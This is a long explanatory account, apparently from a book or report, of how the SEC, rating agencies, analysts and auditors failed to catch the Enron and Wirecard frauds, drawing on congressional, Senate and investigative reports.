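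The SEC division that reviewed company filings had about 330 people, including 107 accountants, for more than 17,000 companies. In fiscal 2001 it reviewed the financial statements in 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, or about 16%. At that rate the average company would be reviewed less than once every six years, while the SEC's goal was once every three. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told CFO magazine that the staff had reviewed about one filing in four in 1990. According to *SEC Operations* (2002), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the SEC's workload began to outgrow its staff in about 1996. The SEC examined 1,350 initial offerings in 2000, up from 805 in 1995, so annual reports got less attention while Enron was moving more of its debts and losses into outside vehicles.

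Enron's annual reports fared as follows:

| Report for | What the SEC's staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Full review | Three letters of comments; Enron amended the report |
| 1992–1994 | No review | |
| 1995 | Full review, because of the Portland merger | Two comments, both about a pension plan |
| 1996 | Full review in three days, for the same merger | No comments |
| 1997 | Review of the financial statements, because two affiliates planned to sell shares | 15 comments; closed in February 1999 |
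| 1998–2000 | No review | |
| 2001 | Selected in advance for review | Enron collapsed before filing it |

SEC staff did three of the four reviews because Enron or an affiliate had a transaction pending, and none of the four because they suspected a problem. The last review shows that the staff had leverage when Enron wanted to sell securities. They sent their comments in September 1998, and Enron still hadn't replied nearly four months later, when it filed to sell more securities in January 1999. The staff said the sale would have to wait for satisfactory answers, and Enron replied within two days of filing.

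Soon after Enron's collapse, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2002) asked the SEC whether it had broken its own policy by leaving the company's annual reports unread for three years. By the SEC's count it had not, because the three years between reviews ran from the end of the last one, in February 1999, and Enron was not due for another until 2002.

Enron's size, good credit rating and famous auditor may also have reassured the screeners, but the SEC kept its criteria secret and nothing in the Senate account of the screening confirms this. The staff admitted that Enron's report for 2000 would not have met their other criteria either, even though the company was growing at an extraordinary rate and had changed from an energy business into a trading business. The SEC knew about the change. In early 2001, when most of Enron's revenue came from trading, the SEC moved the company's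 filings to the group that handled financial companies, but that group did not review any of them before the collapse.

The Wall Street Journal gave a different account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). It reported that the SEC had planned to review Enron's 2000 report but postponed the review for a year to wait for better data on derivatives. The SEC refused to comment. If that account is right, someone at the SEC had noticed Enron and chose to delay the review.

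### What stood in the unread reports

The best-known warning is note 16 to the accounts for 2000, seven paragraphs about deals with an unnamed "related party". This was Fastow's partnership LJM2, but readers had to find his name in a separate document that Enron sent to shareholders. According to the note, Enron had recorded about $500 million of revenue from derivatives (the Raptor hedges) that offset falls in the value of its own investments. Enron did not explain how its partner could afford to cover such losses.

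The note also covered Enron's sale of "dark fiber", capacity on fiber-optic cables not yet in use, to a partnership run by its own finance chief. Enron received $30 million in cash and a $70 million promissory note, and booked a gross margin of $67 million. The fiber's book value must therefore have been about $33 million, a third of the sale price.

Elsewhere in the report, Enron listed more than 50 pages of affiliates. It owned half or slightly less of several of them, which kept them off its balance sheet. It also mentioned that some contracts provided for early settlement if its shares fell below set prices, which ranged from $28.20 to $55, or if it lost its investment-grade credit rating. It did not say that almost $4 billion was at stake.

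Readers could not have uncovered the whole fraud from Enron's public reports. The reports contained hints of conflicts of interest and odd profits, but Enron had hidden the side agreements and false valuations from outsiders. The 1997 report, the last one the SEC reviewed, mentioned neither special purpose entities nor deals with insiders, although one such entity, Chewco, already existed. An accounting professor who reread it for the Senate investigators found it "murky" but saw no sign of fraud on its face. The clues still made some investors wary. The pension manager TIAA-CREF had kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because Enron had many off-balance-sheet entities.

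The SEC could demand answers from Enron, but their value depended on when it asked. Enron filed its report for 2000 in April 2001, and staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs concede that a review then would probably have done little more than hasten the collapse. The report for 1999, filed in March 2000, was a better chance. It included an earlier version of note 16, which disclosed that a senior officer controlled LJM1 and LJM2. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, the committee's leaders (2002) argued that questions at that point might have prevented some of the losses. Their argument is good, because Enron was still setting up the Raptors that spring. But Enron would have had Andersen's approval to cite, and SEC reviewers who did not examine what the numbers were based on might have accepted its answer.

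### Who watched the auditors

The SEC's reliance on auditors was riskier because no independent body checked them. The SEC had the power to write auditing standards but left the job to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association. The AICPA could also expel members for misconduct, but it tended to be lenient with accountants from the most established firms. State boards licensed accountants and could bar them, but lacked the staff to monitor them. A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the AICPA, oversaw the standard-setting for 25 years. After a run of scandals in the 1970s, Representative John Moss proposed a separate regulator for auditors, but Congress never adopted his bill.

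Audit firms also reviewed each other's work, under a system called peer review. This gave them a reason to be lenient, because a firm that was hard on a rival could expect the same treatment when its own turn came. The SEC had been preparing a report on flaws in the system but dropped it after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001, according to a newspaper story summarized in CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002). Despite peer review, all five of the big firms had at least one major audit failure in those years.

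Arthur Levitt, Pitt's predecessor as SEC chairman, had warned of the problem in 1998, when he accused managers, auditors and analysts of playing "a game of nods and winks" over company profits. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban audit firms from selling much of their consulting work to companies they audited. The accounting profession and members of Congress objected strongly. In September Kenneth Lay wrote to Levitt to oppose the plan, which threatened the fees that compromised Andersen's audit of Enron. David Duncan, Andersen's partner on that audit, later testified that he and an Andersen lobbyist had enlisted Lay to write the letter.

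The rule Levitt settled for in November 2000 was much weaker than the ban he had sought. It prohibited a limited number of services and mainly required companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. The original ban would have removed much of Andersen's income from non-audit work for Enron, but too late to stop Andersen from advising on Chewco or the first Raptors.

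### The SEC's answer

The SEC's staff told Senate investigators that they had never meant their reviews to be a second audit. One of them called the process a "desk audit", limited to what a person could learn without leaving their desk. Staff checked whether a company had explained its accounting policies, not whether it had applied them honestly. If a company lied about its revenue, a routine review might well miss it. The SEC therefore had no way of its own to notice when an auditor stopped doing its job.

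CNN/Money's *Panel* (2002) reports that Pitt blamed the years under Levitt and said the problems went back to 1992. He had a point about the unread filings, but he left out Levitt's fight with the audit firms. Senator Lieberman blamed the agency's whole approach, complaining that it had left the search for fraud "largely to others". GAO had reached a milder version of the same conclusion in March 2002, finding that the SEC had coped with its workload by sticking to the basic duties the law required, which made it "largely reactive". The SEC generally agreed.

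The SEC was short of staff, but that doesn't explain why it left Enron's filings in particular unread. Its full review of Enron's 1996 report had taken three days, and a letter asking whether the company was keeping the promises it made in 1992 would have taken less. In December 2001, within weeks of the bankruptcy, the SEC announced that it would screen the annual reports of the country's 500 largest companies every year. By the following August it had screened more than 400 and sent comments on about 100, before it received any of the extra money Congress had authorized. It could have started screening the largest companies years earlier, and Enron would have been near the top of the list.

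## Rating agencies, analysts and the early critics of Enron

The SEC did not read Enron's last three annual reports, but it was the job of rating agencies and bank analysts to follow the company. The agencies vouched for Enron until four days before its bankruptcy, and most of the analysts continued to vouch for it until well into November 2001. A few outsiders with no special access had turned against Enron up to a year earlier, relying mainly on its public reports.

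### Why Enron needed its rating

The three agencies that rated Enron's debt were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Grades run from AAA down to D, which means the company has defaulted. Grades of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and lower grades are "junk". Moody's uses slightly different letters for the same steps. From March 2000, all three agencies rated Enron BBB+ or its equivalent, three steps above junk.

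Legislators and regulators had written this border into law. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs counted at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and rules that referred to ratings from agencies the SEC recognised. By 2001 the SEC recognised only these three. Many of the state rules limited which bonds insurers and public funds could buy.

Enron depended on its rating more than most companies. Anyone who buys gas for delivery in five years has to trust that the seller will still exist by then, so a junk rating would have driven Enron's trading partners away. Enron had also signed contracts with rating triggers, clauses that make a debt fall due early if the borrower's rating drops. It would owe $690 million at once if S&P cut it to BBB-. It would also have to repay $2.4 billion for a financing vehicle called Osprey and $915 million for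 another called Marlin if two conditions were met: any of the three agencies rated Enron as junk, and its shares were below a set price. By late October 2001 the shares had fallen far enough, so only the rating still protected Enron from those two payments.

### October and November 2001

In early October Enron's assistant treasurer told Moody's and S&P that the company would soon write off $1 billion of bad investments and announce the $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. He described the cut only as an accounting adjustment. Kenneth Lay then phoned both agencies to promise that Enron would sell assets if necessary. According to the committee's staff, neither agency asked him about the equity.

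The table shows how the agencies and 15 analysts at large brokerage firms reacted as the news got worse.

| Date | News about Enron | Moody's: steps above junk | S&P | Fitch | Analysts advising "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | The Wall Street Journal reports on Fastow's partnerships | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 24 October | Fastow leaves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 31 October | The SEC's inquiry becomes formal | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
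| 8 November | Enron restates more than four years of accounts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 28 November | The planned merger with Dynegy fails | Junk | Junk | Junk | 4 |
| 2 December | Bankruptcy | Junk | Junk | Junk | 1 |

Moody's put Enron on review on 16 October, but no agency lowered Enron's rating until the company had drawn all of its $3 billion in bank credit, a sign that it was running out of cash. The agencies said they judged long-term strength, yet they worried mostly about the next few weeks. When Moody's explained its first downgrade, it mentioned neither the SEC's inquiry nor the possibility of fraud.

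S&P went further and reassured the public. On 29 October its analyst Todd Shipman said on CNN that Enron's chance of keeping roughly the same rating was "excellent in the long term". On 2 November he and his superior, Ronald Barone, held a public conference call in which Barone said he was "very confident" that nothing else was lurking in Enron's partnerships. Barone explained the remark under oath at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing with all three agencies, transcribed in *Rating the Raters* (2002). He said Enron's new president and finance chief had told him they would be surprised to find anything more, but conceded that Enron's officials had also told him they didn't know what else was out there.

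A week after the call, S&P cut Enron to BBB-, which triggered the $690 million debt under a clause S&P didn't know existed. It learned of the clause on 19 November, when Enron disclosed it in a quarterly report. Enron's officials claimed the current management hadn't known about it either. S&P confirmed the investment-grade rating the next day. None of the agencies had ever asked Enron whether it had triggers beyond the ones they knew about.

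### The downgrade that could sink the company

By November, downgrading Enron to junk could have helped cause the very default that a junk rating warns of. The downgrade would have made about $3.3 billion due for Osprey and Marlin and driven away Enron's remaining trading partners. Enron's one hope was Dynegy, a competitor that agreed on 9 November to take it over and provide $1.5 billion in cash. All three agencies told Senate staff that they kept Enron above junk until 28 November only because of the planned merger.

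Around 7 November, Moody's rating committee voted to cut Enron to two steps below investment grade, because the draft merger terms made it too easy for Dynegy and the banks to walk away. Before Moody's published the decision, senior bankers from Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, which were financing the merger, phoned the agency and met one of its executives. The banks and Dynegy then promised more money, made it harder for Dynegy to back out and removed rating triggers from the financing. Moody's gave Enron the lowest investment-grade rating instead.

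John Diaz of Moody's testified that the new terms, not the calls, had changed the decision, and that fear of bringing Enron down would not have stopped a downgrade. The terms did improve, so this is plausible. But Senator Robert Bennett pointed out that Enron still needed enough cash to last until the merger, the merger had to close, and the combined company had to be sound. If each had an independent 80% chance, all three would happen about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). They were surely related, which makes the odds somewhat better, but few bondholders would expect such odds from an investment-grade company.

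The agencies did face the dilemma in November 2001, but it doesn't explain why they had asked so little in the years before, when they could have questioned Enron's finance staff privately without frightening anyone.

### What the agencies knew and didn't ask

The rating agencies were unusually well placed to question Enron. Under an SEC rule called Regulation FD, a company may not give important news to favored analysts before it tells everyone else. The rule exempted rating agencies, so they could see forecasts and debts that Enron kept from the market.

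The rating agencies asked how much of Enron's profit came from trading and how much from the other businesses it reported in the same division. The chief credit officer of Moody's called this information "fundamental". Enron replied that it didn't have that level of detail, which was either untrue or a sign of very bad management. The committee's staff found that the agencies accepted the answer. The agencies could have withdrawn the rating for lack of information, but never raised the possibility.

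S&P's analysts also did not look at Enron's public proxy statement, which was separate from the annual report and named Fastow as LJM2's general partner. They assumed without checking that note 16 in the annual report described Osprey and Marlin. The analysts at Moody's and Fitch did not fully understand the note and said they cared only about how the transactions in it affected cash.

Barone's defense was that Enron had been "a fraud problem", not a ratings problem. He said that S&P relied on audited accounts, employed no forensic accountants and couldn't issue subpoenas. Enron did deceive the agencies. In late 1999 and early 2000 it gave them a "kitchen sink" analysis that supposedly listed all its obligations outside the balance sheet but left out Chewco, LJM1 and LJM2. Barone complained that the Raptors were missing too, but Enron had not yet set them up. Moody's raised Enron's rating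 in March 2000 after reviewing the information, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Credit-rating firm claims Enron lied*. Enron also hid from the agencies the bank loans it had disguised as energy trades.

The defense is sound for those loans, because nobody could have found them in a public filing. S&P had added between $2 billion and $4 billion of other off-balance-sheet obligations to Enron's debt when it calculated the rating. The defense is much weaker for LJM2. Diaz first told the senators that Enron had never disclosed the partnerships, then agreed that note 16 referred to LJM2 and that Moody's could have dug deeper. Fitch's analyst, Ralph Pellecchia, recalled that Enron had presented the LJM deals to Fitch as a way to transfer risk to sophisticated investors.

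Enron paid for its ratings, as most borrowers do. The usual fee was 0.02% or 0.03% of a deal, or $200,000 to $300,000 on a $1 billion bond. The company-pays model probably explains less here than it did with Andersen, because Enron couldn't do without ratings, and S&P and Fitch had for years turned down its requests for a higher one. The committee's staff put more weight on the lack of consequences for the agencies. American courts had treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech, and the SEC had never taken enforcement action against an agency over one.

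The agencies also pointed to their good record. Fewer than 1% of AAA bonds default within ten years. But most companies publish roughly honest accounts, so an agency that believes every company it rates will usually be right. Its record is weak evidence of how well it would rate a company that lies.

### Fifteen analysts and their employers

Equity analysts had less access and stronger reasons to be optimistic. In early August 2001, 13 of the 15 analysts advised investors to buy Enron's shares. By 17 October, after the shares had fallen further, all 15 did. Carol Coale of Prudential was the first to advise selling, on 24 October. The next day, Anatol Feygin of J.P. Morgan wrote that his firm had "full faith in the propriety of Fastow's involvement" with the partnerships. Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston called Enron a "strong buy" until 29 November, when the shares closed at 36 cents.

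The analysts' employers earned a lot from Enron, though the committee's staff gave no total. Enron sold securities about 30 times in 2000 and 2001, and banks earned fees each time. J.P. Morgan may have earned as much as $100 million on gas trades with Enron. Five banks, among them Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and Credit Suisse First Boston, reportedly put $82 million into Fastow's partnerships. Sherron Watkins testified that Fastow had threatened to cut off banks that refused to invest. Confidentiality agreements stopped the banks from telling their own analysts about these stakes, so the analysts kept recommending Enron without knowing about them.

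Merrill Lynch is the clearest case of pressure on a sceptical analyst. In 1998 its investment bankers wrote to the firm's president that Enron was threatening to withhold business unless Merrill improved its rating of Enron's stock. Merrill's analyst for Enron left soon afterwards, and the replacement immediately changed the rating to "buy". The law professor John Coffee cited to Congress a profession-wide survey in which 61% of analysts said they had suffered retaliation, such as a threat of dismissal, for negative research. Fewer than 2% of analysts' recommendations in 2001 were to sell.

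Four analysts who covered Enron told the Senate that none of this had influenced them. Nothing proves they were lying, and analysts' ratings can be biased without anyone lying if banks mostly promote optimists. The economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found that optimism helped analysts get promoted more than accuracy did.

The analysts also said that Enron had fooled them. Launer had visited a busy new trading floor at Enron in 1998 and later read in the press that the company had staged the scene, which Enron's executives denied. Senator Lieberman recalled at the hearing on the rating agencies that another analyst had been reassured by the agencies' access to inside information. The agencies, in turn, relied on Andersen's audits.

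### What the early critics worked from

The analysts claimed that their advice was reasonable given the public information. Several people had already drawn a different conclusion from it.

On 20 September 2000, the reporter Jonathan Weil questioned in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal whether energy traders' profits, which were largely not in cash, depended too much on accounting. James Chanos, who ran the New York investment firm Kynikos Associates, read the article and then studied Enron. He noticed low returns on the money invested in the business, large and frequent share sales by executives, and accounts that were hard to follow. In November 2000 he began selling the shares short. Their price stayed between $70 and $80 until February, so he made no profit for months.

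Early in 2001 Chanos met Launer and Raymond Niles, who covered Enron for Salomon Smith Barney. Chanos later testified that they saw some of the same troubling signs he had and that one of them called Enron a "trust me" story. Both confirmed the meeting but said they had relied on the strength of Enron's core business.

Bethany McLean's article "Is Enron Overpriced?" appeared in Fortune in March 2001. She worked from Enron's financial statements, which she found almost impenetrable, and from interviews with people expected to understand them. Analysts at Goldman Sachs and Bear Stearns who believed in the company admitted they couldn't work out how it made money. Shipman of S&P told her, "If you figure it out, let me know." Enron compared its methods to Coca-Cola's secret formula. McLean didn't accuse anyone of fraud, but she warned that the combination of high expectations and obscure accounts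 could end in a nasty surprise.

Off Wall Street, a small independent research firm, made the most detailed case against Enron. In May 2001, with the shares near $60, it valued them at $30 and advised its clients to sell. It showed that profit margins in trading were shrinking as the market matured. It also flagged the deals with Fastow's partnership and calculated that sales of dark fiber to a related party had added 4 cents a share to one quarter's profit, enough for Enron to beat expectations. Launer heard these points from his own clients and thought they were easy to answer. BaFin later treated Wirecard's critics more harshly than this.

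These critics found weak returns, profits without cash and a finance chief who did business with his own employer, but none of them found the cash pledged to Barclays or the early payouts that LJM2 received from the Raptors. Their findings were reason enough to avoid the shares, though the committee's staff noted that signs of an overpriced share are not always signs of fraud. The critics also look better in hindsight. The accounting expert Howard Schilit told the Senate that an hour with Enron's accounts had given him three pages of warnings, but he spent that hour in February 2002, when he knew what to look for. Few people remember short sellers' bets against companies that turned out to be sound.

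Outsiders could not have known about the fraud, but they could have seen the risk. Chanos and Off Wall Street published or traded on their doubts well before Enron collapsed, and the bank analysts had the same filings plus regular contact with Enron's managers.

### The Watkins letter

Unlike the outside critics, Sherron Watkins worked at Enron. She wrote her letter to Lay on 15 August 2001, the day after Jeffrey Skilling suddenly resigned and Lay returned as chief executive, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). The seven-page letter was unsigned. Fox News quotes her warning that to "the layman on the street" Enron seemed to be hiding losses, and she added that several other senior employees shared her concerns. She later met with Lay for an hour and brought documents. Around the same time, he was telling employees that the company's growth had "never been more certain" and, as Salon's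 *Ken Lay* (2002) recounts, telling the press that it had no accounting issues.

Watkins also took her concerns to David Duncan and two other partners at Andersen, according to Time. Andersen therefore had her warning in August, while its accountants were still working on Enron's third-quarter results. The course readings in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002) include her letter next to an Andersen memo, dated 21 August, about a "client accounting inquiry".

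Enron gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a Houston law firm that had advised on some of the deals in question. Andersen's accountants helped to re-examine transactions they had approved. If either firm had found a serious fault, it would have been criticizing its own work. Watkins testified at Lay's trial that she had objected to both firms (CNN Money, *Enron's whistle blower details sinking ship*, 2006).

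Vinson & Elkins reported on 15 October, the day before Enron announced the cut in equity. It called the deals "creative and aggressive" but concluded that nobody had reason to think them inappropriate "from a technical standpoint", according to CNN Money (2002). The inquiry most needed an opinion on that technical question from an accountant new to the deals.

At the trial, the lawyer questioning Watkins suggested that Lay could not have hired another accounting firm without the approval of the board's audit committee. She called this "totally untrue", because the restriction covered only audits, and said that Enron had used PricewaterhouseCoopers several times for other work. In any case, asking the audit committee would not have been hard. A few months later the board's investigators went to one of Andersen's competitors for accounting advice.

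## EY and Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard's central lie was much simpler than Enron's accounts, which took experts months to untangle. The company claimed to have well over a billion euros in trust accounts in Asia, but the money did not exist. An auditor can test such a claim by writing to the bank. Wirecard's auditor was the German arm of EY, one of the four largest audit firms left after Andersen's collapse. It gave Wirecard unqualified opinions for about a decade, and for years it accepted letters from a trustee instead of the bank confirmations it needed.

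### What Wirecard claimed to do in Asia

When a customer pays an online shop by card, one firm passes on the data. Another firm, the acquirer, which is usually a bank, collects the payment through the card network and pays the merchant, minus a fee. If the merchant fails to deliver and can't refund the customer, the acquirer has to, so it holds back some of the merchant's money for a while.

Wirecard processed payments for merchants through its own bank. It also claimed to have a second business, third-party acquiring, in which three partner firms processed payments for merchants that Wirecard sent them. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) describes how EY understood this business. The German parliament's inquiry committee had appointed the report's team of accountants, led by Martin Wambach, to examine EY's files. According to EY's working papers,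 Wirecard needed the partners because its bank had no licence in some countries and because many of the merchants sold pornography, gambling or medicines. On this account, Wirecard could have lost its Visa licence if it had too many such customers, and Visa was more lenient in Asia. Wirecard also wanted no direct contracts with these merchants, to protect its reputation. The explanation was believable because it was embarrassing for Wirecard, and it accounted for the missing paperwork.

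On paper, the business worked like this:

1. Wirecard referred a merchant to a partner, and the merchant signed a contract with the partner.
2. The merchant paid a processing fee. If the fee was €5, the partner might keep €2 and owe Wirecard €3. Wirecard then recorded €5 of revenue, €2 of costs and a claim of €3 against the partner.
3. Under the contract, the partner had to pay Wirecard the €3 six to nine months later.
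4. Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses, so the partner held on to the €3 as security.
5. The security supposedly went into an account that a trustee managed, and Wirecard counted the money as its own.

Wirecard could report large profits for years without receiving much cash because of the security its partners could demand. For prepaid sales, such as subscriptions, this could be 33% of a year's sales. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's commission from one partner came to 4.4% of the payments it processed. At that rate, Wirecard would need seven and a half years of commissions on prepaid sales to cover the security on them (33 ÷ 4.4), and the security would increase if those sales grew.

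An ordinary acquirer protects itself against losses with the merchant's money. Wirecard had only referred the merchants, yet it was putting up large sums of its own, and EY did not discuss in its papers whether this was normal in the industry. Every year from 2015 to 2018, EY repeated in the same words that Wirecard's managers had identified no liability risks, even as Wirecard's partners held more and more security against losses.

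Recording the whole €5 as revenue also made Wirecard look bigger. Rödl & Partner calculated that about 27% of the group's revenue in 2015 consisted of entries for which no cash moved. The inquiry committee held EY largely responsible for this treatment because EY had proposed it in a paper, according to an extract published by the investor association European Investors. The committee was slightly wrong to say the method inflated the balance sheet. In EY's example, only the €3 claim appears there, so the method inflated revenue and costs but not assets. If the committee is right about the paper, EY helped shape the accounting it later approved, as Andersen had with Enron's.

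On paper, the third-party business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) quotes Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial, as saying the court had found no sign at all that the business existed.

### Why a trustee's letter is weaker than a bank's

A trustee holds money on someone else's behalf. Until late 2019, Wirecard's trustee in Singapore supposedly kept the security in bank accounts there. A law firm then took over as trustee, and the money supposedly moved to banks in the Philippines.

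The bank keeps its own records, which neither Wirecard nor the trustee can change, and it has little reason to lie for either of them. The trustee was a small firm that worked for Wirecard. If only the trustee had confirmed a balance, a dishonest manager could fake it with the trustee's help or by forging a letter from the firm.

EY could have written to the bank, at an address it had found independently, and asked for a direct reply. The bank would have told EY whether the account existed, who owned it, its year-end balance and whether anyone else had a claim on the money. This would not have proved that the commissions were real, because a company can borrow money and hold it in an account for a few days. To check the commissions, an auditor also needs account statements that show who paid the money in. But at Wirecard, asking whether the account existed would have been enough. According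 to the audit blog Ciferi, the Singapore bank OCBC later said it had never kept such an account for Wirecard or the trustee.

KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board ordered, describes the evidence that existed for 2016 to 2018.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the partners | Wirecard and the partners | Whether any card payments took place |
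| Quarterly statements of commissions | The partners | Whether merchants had paid any fees |
| Letters confirming what the partners owed | The partners | Whether they had the money |
| Letters confirming the trust accounts, for about €1 billion of payments | The trustee | Whether a bank held the money |
| Account statements for €85 million of payments | Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary of Wirecard | Whether real commissions lay behind the payments |

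Only about 8% of the money Wirecard claimed to have received from its partners in those three years appeared on any bank statement, and Wirecard owned the bank. The other documents all came from Wirecard, its partners or its trustee. They were consistent with one another, but they could also have been consistent if those parties were colluding.

finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Födisch confronted Wirecard's former head of accounting with plainly forged trust balances of €660 million. The trustee had supposedly confirmed the balances for December 2017 in a letter dated March 2017, nine months too early. The head of accounting received that letter in March 2018 and got a new version with a plausible date a day later. The balances in the new version had also changed by millions of euros, which correcting the date did not require. He told the court that he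 had not dealt with the details and could not explain the changes.

### From a special examination to ten years of audits

EY's work for Wirecard seems to have begun with a dispute about cash. According to a reader's summary of an American lawsuit against EY, posted under dpa-AFX's *Urteil in Sicht*, Wirecard hired EY to examine claims that it was passing off customers' money as its own. EY reportedly found no problems in 2008 and became Wirecard's auditor soon afterwards. Ciferi gives a similar account and dates EY's first audit to the 2009 accounts. Both sources are weak, but if they are right, EY had a reason to trust its earlier work, because finding false cash later would have meant asking what it had missed in 2008.

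By March 2016 EY had described the third-party business in a long memorandum, and Rödl & Partner credited EY with studying the business intensively. But EY tested its understanding mainly by asking the people who ran the company. Wirecard's finance chief and its head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, signed a paper confirming that EY had understood Wirecard's role correctly. EY also visited partners and asked them about it. Rödl & Partner found no contracts between the partners and their merchants or banks in the files, and no correspondence showing that Wirecard looked after the merchants as it claimed.

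The memorandum also covers the safety of the money, which the partners at that time had no duty to keep in restricted accounts or with a trustee. EY noted that Wirecard's managers checked in regular meetings that the partners had not spent it, and that nobody kept formal records of these checks. The managers also relied on industry gossip, or keeping an "ear to the market", to hear whether a partner was in trouble. This was a serious weakness in the protection of hundreds of millions of euros, but EY treated it as just how the business worked.

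In the late summer of 2016 EY received a much more direct warning. A whistleblower alleged that Wirecard had manipulated its accounts and that its staff had tried to bribe an auditor in India, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. Wirecard's board hired a separate anti-fraud team from EY to investigate, under the name Project Ring. EY now had one team auditing Wirecard's accounts and another investigating, also for Wirecard, whether someone had falsified them.

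Project Ring was still under way in spring 2017, when EY had to give its opinion on the 2016 accounts. EY's auditors made demands of Wirecard's managers until late March and were in contact with the supervisory board before it met on 5 April to discuss the accounts. EY again issued an unqualified opinion. According to KPMG's *Informationsband Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), a volume of annexes to its report, the anti-fraud team wrote a status memo in March 2018, and the project then ended after Wirecard emailed the team. An investigation does little to protect outsiders if the suspected company can end it this way.

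Whatever became of Project Ring, the auditors could still have withheld their own opinion or demanded better evidence. In February 2019, soon after the first of that year's Financial Times articles, EY reportedly warned APAS, the German overseer of auditors, of suspected irregularities in the 2018 accounts. The Bundestag's *Konzernabschlüsse der Wirecard AG* includes a parliamentary question that mentions this warning, citing the Berliner Zeitung. EY then gave those accounts an unqualified opinion too.

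The 2018 audit is the hardest to defend. Wirecard had bought the payment systems of two of its partners, Al Alam and Senjo, effective from the start of that year, so it should have been able to give EY access to them. But Rödl & Partner noted in a later addendum that EY had not audited these systems. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, the addendum concludes that EY appeared to have checked the revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Those confirmations contained inconsistencies that could have alerted EY.

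### KPMG's six months at Wirecard

Under pressure from the press reports, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, one of EY's main competitors, at the end of October 2019 to trace the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 back to its origin. KPMG also looked into allegations about lending, Singapore and India.

Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate. The management board claimed to have taken no minutes at its meetings. The trustee in Singapore had ended its contract during the investigation and no longer answered Wirecard's inquiries, which left KPMG without the bank statements it needed. KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had checked the reliability of this trustee or its replacement. The management board's resolution appointing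 the replacement was dated February 2020, although the accounts had moved to the replacement the previous autumn.

A discrepancy over meeting minutes should have worried EY as well. Wirecard told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners for 2016 and 2017. On 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report, EY handed over minutes of those meetings. Either Wirecard had forgotten giving them to EY, or somebody had produced them only for EY.

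KPMG could not say whether the revenue existed, and called this an "obstacle to the investigation". Wirecard presented the result as a success, announcing on 28 April that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting (Wirecard, *KPMG delivers report on special investigation*, 2020). Investors who read the report disagreed, and the shares fell by 26%, according to Busvine (2020), in *Wirecard shares crash 26% after critical KPMG audit*. Storbeck and McCrum (2020) reported that KPMG had also failed to identify the owners of a Mauritius fund that appeared to have made about €300 million as a middleman when Wirecard bought businesses in India for €340 million.

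A few days later, Wirecard also claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", citing contracts, invoices and balance confirmations. The claim was self-serving, but it described the standard EY had apparently applied. KPMG had seen the same kind of evidence and decided it was not enough.

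KPMG had some advantages over EY. It began after the press had named the suspicious partners, and its task was to investigate allegations. It pointed out that a forensic investigation requires more evidence than an annual audit. But KPMG could also be deceived. In spring 2020 Wirecard gave it more than 200 million records of supposed card payments from December 2019. In its interim analysis, KPMG found no significant reason to doubt that they were authentic, though it stressed that the work was unfinished. If the Munich court is right about the business, those records did not describe real third-party payments.

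### The refusal to certify the 2019 accounts

For the 2019 accounts, EY did obtain letters that appeared to come from banks. Two of them, dated 16 and 17 March 2020, named Wirecard companies as the owners of the trust money. KPMG would not rely on these letters until the banks' central offices had confirmed the balances to it directly, and the pandemic had delayed those confirmations. Its caution was justified, because a bank letter is much weaker evidence if it reaches the auditor through the company, the trustee or a single branch employee.

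According to Ciferi, the Philippine banks eventually told EY that the documents were fabricated. On 16 and 17 June EY reported to BaFin that it had received false confirmations for €1.9 billion, and it refused to certify the accounts. Wirecard admitted the gap the next day. EY's refusal shows how much power an auditor has over a listed company. If EY had made the same inquiry to the banks in an earlier year, the fraud might have ended much sooner.

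### EY's defence

EY has called Wirecard an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world who set out to deceive investors and auditors. It maintains that its staff worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith". The evidence partly supports EY's account. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confessed to most of the charges against him and played a central part in setting up the network of sham companies that supplied the false revenue. Auditors who visit a company's business partner will be misled if the person they meet is an accomplice.

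Such a conspiracy explains why the partners and the trustee confirmed each other's figures, but not why EY relied so much on them. Auditors look for evidence from outside a group because its members may collude, and a large bank in Singapore was outside this one. BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* cites an anonymous source who said the Wambach report lists about 11 occasions on which EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. The source added that EY took its evidence from the company's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks.

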